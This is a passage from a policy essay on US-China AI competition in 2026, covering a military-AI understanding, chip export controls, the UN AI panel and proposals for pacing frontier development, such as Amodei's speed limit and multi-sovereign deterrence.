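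These are different standards, since a drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the first but perhaps not the second. The wording matters because the US and Chinese armed forces are both moving towards more automation. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved, but might do little more than approve them.

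VOA also reports that no written statement from the meeting contained the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The new understanding covers much more than the 2024 nuclear one, but the White House put the 2024 one in writing. Verification would be very difficult in any case, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program made a decision inside a military headquarters.

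Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. It also reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Domestic pressure may have contributed to the announcement, which came during a series of US technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director.

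Bessent made clear that the competition would continue. He said the United States had to stay ahead, and that leading American laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By his account, then, both countries accepted the same limit on using AI but no limit on developing it.

### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, which were due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which avoided the ban on buying the chips themselves. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

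Overseas data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies will need American permission to receive certain advanced chips. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* gives the threshold as 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, the measure used in American export rules. That equals about 760 H100s, far too few for satellites to detect reliably, so enforcement will depend heavily on company records. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, with some exemptions for American companies.

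The rule restrains China's development without its consent and places no similar limits on American companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but the meeting went ahead. Reports of smuggled chips probably influenced the timing. Whatever the motive, the rule gave Chinese observers another reason to see American talk of safety as containment.

The next opportunity for the two presidents is the G20 summit in Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a fourth meeting there as expected. According to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), Washington is narrowing the agenda to economic priorities, which makes a broad agreement on AI among all the members less likely.

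Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI between the United States and China "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Chan is right, the lead makes small agreements easier to reach but a treaty harder, because a government that feels safely ahead can talk at little risk but sees little reason to accept a limit.

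### The United Nations

The UN has built the most inclusive AI institutions so far. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence about AI's opportunities and risks but may not tell governments what to do. Governments can compare policies at the dialogue.

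The United States opposed even this panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint its members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour but gave up little by doing so, since the panel cannot inspect a data centre or limit a training run.

A scientific panel might still help rivals out of a trust dilemma by giving them a shared estimate of the danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done something similar, though emissions kept rising for decades after its first report. It will be harder for a panel to create common knowledge between the two countries that matter most if the US government disowns its findings.

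### Which restraint rivals matched

| Episode | What the party gave up | Did rivals match it? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | A head start of about a year | No | The company's own caution |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Nothing; it withdrew a promise of restraint | Others already had exceptions | Rivalry |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a release, August to September 2026 | Training time and a product launch | Only in part, by Anthropic after its own incidents | Incidents |
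| Embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | Some secrecy | Yes, by OpenAI with less access | Incidents, public pressure and reputation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Some control over oversight | Yes, six companies signed together | Political and public pressure |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Almost nothing | Yes, but it lacks definitions | Shared fear of misunderstanding |
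| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Freedom to automate major military actions | Reportedly yes | Shared interest in human control |

Rivals matched each other's restraint mainly when doing so barely slowed them down. When a developer gave up training time or a release, it acted alone or at the same time as a company with similar problems. No agreement between companies or governments has yet limited the size or capability of the models anyone may train.

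The record is too short to rule out either rivalry or international agreement as a route to restraint. No government has publicly offered to slow its developers if a rival does the same, so nobody knows how a rival would respond. Nor has any group of states signed an agreement with inspectors and limits on training, so there is no compliance to measure. The pauses of 2026 show that a frontier developer can stop for weeks and survive commercially, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI alone decided when to end its August pause.

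## Combining rivalry and agreement

A treaty needs someone to punish violations, and no international body can force the United States or China to comply. Rivals can punish each other, but without a treaty they have no inspectors and no agreed limits. Several proposals therefore combine rivalry and agreement. For instance, MIRI's draft treaty lets its members disrupt a project that breaks the rules, and the more stable forms of MAIM include inspections.

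These proposals differ on what should come first. Some begin with a threat meant to lead to an agreement. Others begin with an offer or with a step that one party takes alone.

### Threats before and after signing

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He says the United States should therefore first threaten to throttle China's development, to get a deal that binds both countries.

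Such a threat works only if Beijing believes the throttling will stop once it agrees, and American policy has given it little reason to believe that. In September the US trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda of the AI talks, so nothing China offered there could have ended them.

Threats are also useful after a treaty is in force, and the treaty can make milder threats sufficient. In the earlier worked example, a state gained 0.3 by racing against a restrained rival if it considered a catastrophe only as bad as victory was good. Suppose spies would catch a secret project 40% of the time, and the rival would then respond half the time. To deter cheating, the punishment would have to inflict a loss of more than 1.5, which is more than winning is worth. If inspectors raised the chance of detection to 80%, and prior agreement raised the chance of a response to 75%,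 a loss of just over 0.5 would be enough. Sanctions might then suffice where an attack would otherwise be needed.

### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, both choose how to pursue their research and whether to share what they have learned. Luck affects how fast they progress, so neither knows when the race will end. Each advance brings some immediate benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both players when first used. The first to reach transformative AI wins the race and receives a large prize, while the other suffers a loss.

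The leader and the laggard can avoid a race if the laggard gives up one kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither wastes effort rediscovering what the other already knows, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. If either cheats, the other can go back to racing.

Paying the laggard not to race would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in installments, it would stop once the laggard was too far behind to race effectively, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take it and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

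The size of the gap affects both sides of this bargain. If near-term advances are worth little, a laggard that is far behind may stay out of the race. If they are worth more and the final prize is large, Stafford and Trager find that a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100, losses from racing are small, and sharing technology benefits the laggard by 40 but sets the leader back by 20. A laggard with more than a 40% chance of winning would rather race. If its chance is below 20%, the leader would lose less by racing than by sharing. A deal is therefore possible only when the laggard's chance is between 20% and 40%.

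The bargain is still possible when monitoring is imperfect. A leader that hides a discovery often gives up sales of products based on it, though the leader might still use the discovery to get closer to the prize. The model does not specify how to measure research. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had learned up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

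Supporters of combining rivalry and agreement cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under the treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though this is also partly because the United States has promised to defend its allies. Some critics think the civilian assistance spread weapons technology. This objection is stronger for AI, because research that improves a medical model may also improve a military one.

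### Amodei's steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes starting with restraint by companies and moving towards agreements between states. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, who could later check compliance with any joint limit. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He does not insist on this exact order.

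Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so the second step needs help from government. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards first because legislation takes time. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the whole arrangement. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he argues that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules for everyone under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

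For the international step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, each harder to reach than the last.

| Level | What governments would agree | What they would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | No use of AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Whether developers block such uses |
| Common testing | Tests for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Whether the model released is the one tested |
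| Speed limit | A cap on how fast AI systems improve their successors | What AI systems do inside each company |
| Full pacing or a pause | A substantial limit on the overall rate of development | Training and research everywhere |

The first two levels would hardly slow developers down, since they could keep improving a model while waiting for test results. Only the third and fourth would limit the pace of development. Amodei himself calls an agreement on the fourth "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

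He defends the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argues that if both countries slowed from extremely fast to fairly fast progress, they would give up little strategic advantage and gain a good deal of safety. The New Indian Express opinion column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles.

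A waiting period would be easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

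Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the last. A 14-day wait before each new model could help with research would slow the company by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 43%. If self-improvement cut the building time to 30 days, the same waits would slow it by about 32% and 75%. A fixed wait has the greatest effect when self-improvement is fastest. The true effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older model during the wait. An embedded evaluator would need to verify only the dates on which the new model was ready and began to help with research, but a foreign government would have to trust the evaluator.

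Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps that he hopes to formalise. Anthropic has announced specific limits that a competitor could copy, which makes its measures closer to an opening move in tacit bargaining than OpenAI's pauses were.

### The condition that democracies stay ahead

Amodei accepts only a limited slowdown. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, and in November he again called for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

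How long a leader can slow down before the follower catches up depends on whether the follower slows down too. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If the Chinese pace fell by a quarter, the lead would last 28 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to expect Chinese companies to slow somewhat. Besides distilling American models, they save time by adopting methods others have already proved and buying the same training material later at a lower price. Holding back releases might not shorten the American lead at all, while limits on computing power or automated research would probably shorten it somewhat.

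Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on hardware instead. He puts American AI computing power at nine times China's, and argues that this advantage will matter more as computing power increasingly does the work of researchers. Even if the United States used only half of its computing power, it would have 4.5 times as much as China. But if five American companies shared that half equally and China pooled all of its computing power, each company would have slightly less than the Chinese project. Parrack discusses this as one of the ways his argument might fail.

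If these arguments are right, the United States can begin to slow down without a deal, and the condition is less restrictive than it sounds. But the condition still gives China little reason to join, because it requires the weaker side to accept being weaker. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times's objection that Amodei's proposal would also exclude China from AI governance.

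Katzke and Futerman warn that a very large lead could also provoke an attack. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

The New Indian Express column tests the condition against the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the follower races. It argues that greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop, and that losing access to chips does not. The model's formulas support this. If the winner takes all and luck plays a small part, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the harm at which the follower would stop racing from 3.6 to 4.1 times the value of winning. The follower becomes slightly more willing to risk a catastrophe, but its chance of winning if it races falls from 38% to 8%, and the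 overall risk of catastrophe falls from about 6% to about 1%. In this model, a longer lead therefore protects the leader, as Amodei expects, but gives the follower no reason to agree.

The condition interferes least with agreements at the bottom of Amodei's ladder, such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. China can accept that ban without accepting second place in AI, because terrorists threaten both countries regardless of which has the better models. A speed limit is harder to accept because it might lock in the order in which the two countries reach superintelligence.

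### Bringing in more states and companies

Multi-sovereign deterrence would extend MAIM from two rivals to many. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Its decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The organisation could halt a dangerous project by cutting off its access to chips. Member states could also intervene, through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, on their own. Their power to intervene is meant to stop the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

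Under ordinary MAIM, two states with equally capable AI might still race to automate their factories and armies, and a model that runs a factory could later run a weapons programme. The design addresses this gap by putting the chips in shared facilities, where other members could see what the models were doing. The plan would begin with an open coalition, perhaps led by European states, that announced in advance what conduct it would not tolerate. The institution would follow this threat, and deterrence would continue inside it.

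If every state has an off-switch, one of them may use it by mistake or for selfish reasons. If each of ten states had a 2% chance of doing so each year, it would happen in about 18% of years. Requiring any three to act together would cut this to about 0.1%, if their errors were independent. But a state that feared for its survival could then no longer stop a project alone, and having that power was part of the reason for joining. The leading countries would also have to put their most valuable technology under joint control, and nothing in the design makes that easy to accept.

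Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspection. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often the same thing, and inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that governments make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols.

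An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce these standards. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and shut companies that don't comply out of lucrative markets. A selective agreement would come first, and commercial rivalry would then enforce it. This arrangement could make the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions easier to monitor. It would do little about loss of control, because a company could automate its research entirely within the civilian category. A state would also gain most from cheating when the standard worked, because its rivals would then assume that anything without a military marking was harmless.

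Countries outside the contest have their own reason to organise. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) points out that they could lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. Some of them control technology that both need. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. A coalition could put pressure on the United States as well as China by selling only to countries that accepted inspections.

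This leverage would take time to work, because chips already installed would keep running. It could also fail if a single essential supplier gave in to American pressure. If the coalition needed five suppliers, and each had an independent 90% chance of resisting, all five would hold out only 59% of the time. ASML depends on light sources from its American subsidiary, and several possible members rely on the United States for defence. The United States can also use chip exports to apply pressure, as its new licensing rules for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil show.

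| Design | What comes first | What follows | What it would mainly restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib's throttling | Threat | Mutual agreement | Pace |
| Sharing for restraint | Offer of technology | Restraint that each side can withdraw | The most dangerous research |
| Amodei's steps | One company's restraint | Agreement among democracies, then with China | Use first, pace later |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Coalition that announces its red lines | Shared facilities with many off-switches | Pace and use |
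| AI cartel | Agreement among a few states and companies | Enforcement through markets | Military use |
| Middle-power coalition | Agreement among suppliers | Pressure on both leaders to accept rules | Whatever the coalition demands |

### Secrecy against inspection

Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection includes concealing facilities, while reassurance includes letting outsiders see them. A government that tries both may undermine each, because inspectors can't count the chips in a hidden data centre, and a data centre they have visited is easier to attack.

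Disclosing the location of large sites adds little risk of sabotage, since satellites can usually find them anyway. Inspecting networks and software is much riskier, because an inspector might learn exactly what a saboteur needs. Governments could therefore declare their large sites first, promise not to attack one another's, and postpone deeper checks until the inspection equipment reveals less.

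A state that fears sabotage may hide a reserve of 10,000 chips so that it can recover from an attack, and a state that plans to cheat may hide the same number. Inspectors who found the chips could not tell why the state had hidden them. Protecting projects from sabotage also weakens enforcement, because a project that can survive an unprovoked attack can also survive an authorised one.

### Export controls against assurance

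Chip controls can support a treaty if any country that accepts inspections may buy chips, but they weaken assurance if they stay in place whatever China does. Beijing can tell which kind of controls it faces only if Washington says what conduct would end them. Qian argues that fear of losing to China drives the demand for a larger lead more than measured capabilities do. If so, no lead would be enough, and "get ahead first" could justify postponing restraint indefinitely.

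Stafford and Trager's model poses a harder problem for American policy. The bargain it describes works because the laggard stays strong enough to resume the race, which export controls are meant to prevent. Washington could try to reconcile the two by renting China computing power in monitored data centres and cutting off access after a breach. But access that the leader can withdraw is more like a cash payment than shared knowledge. If China came to depend on rented computing power and built less of its own hardware, it would have no way to respond to a broken American promise.
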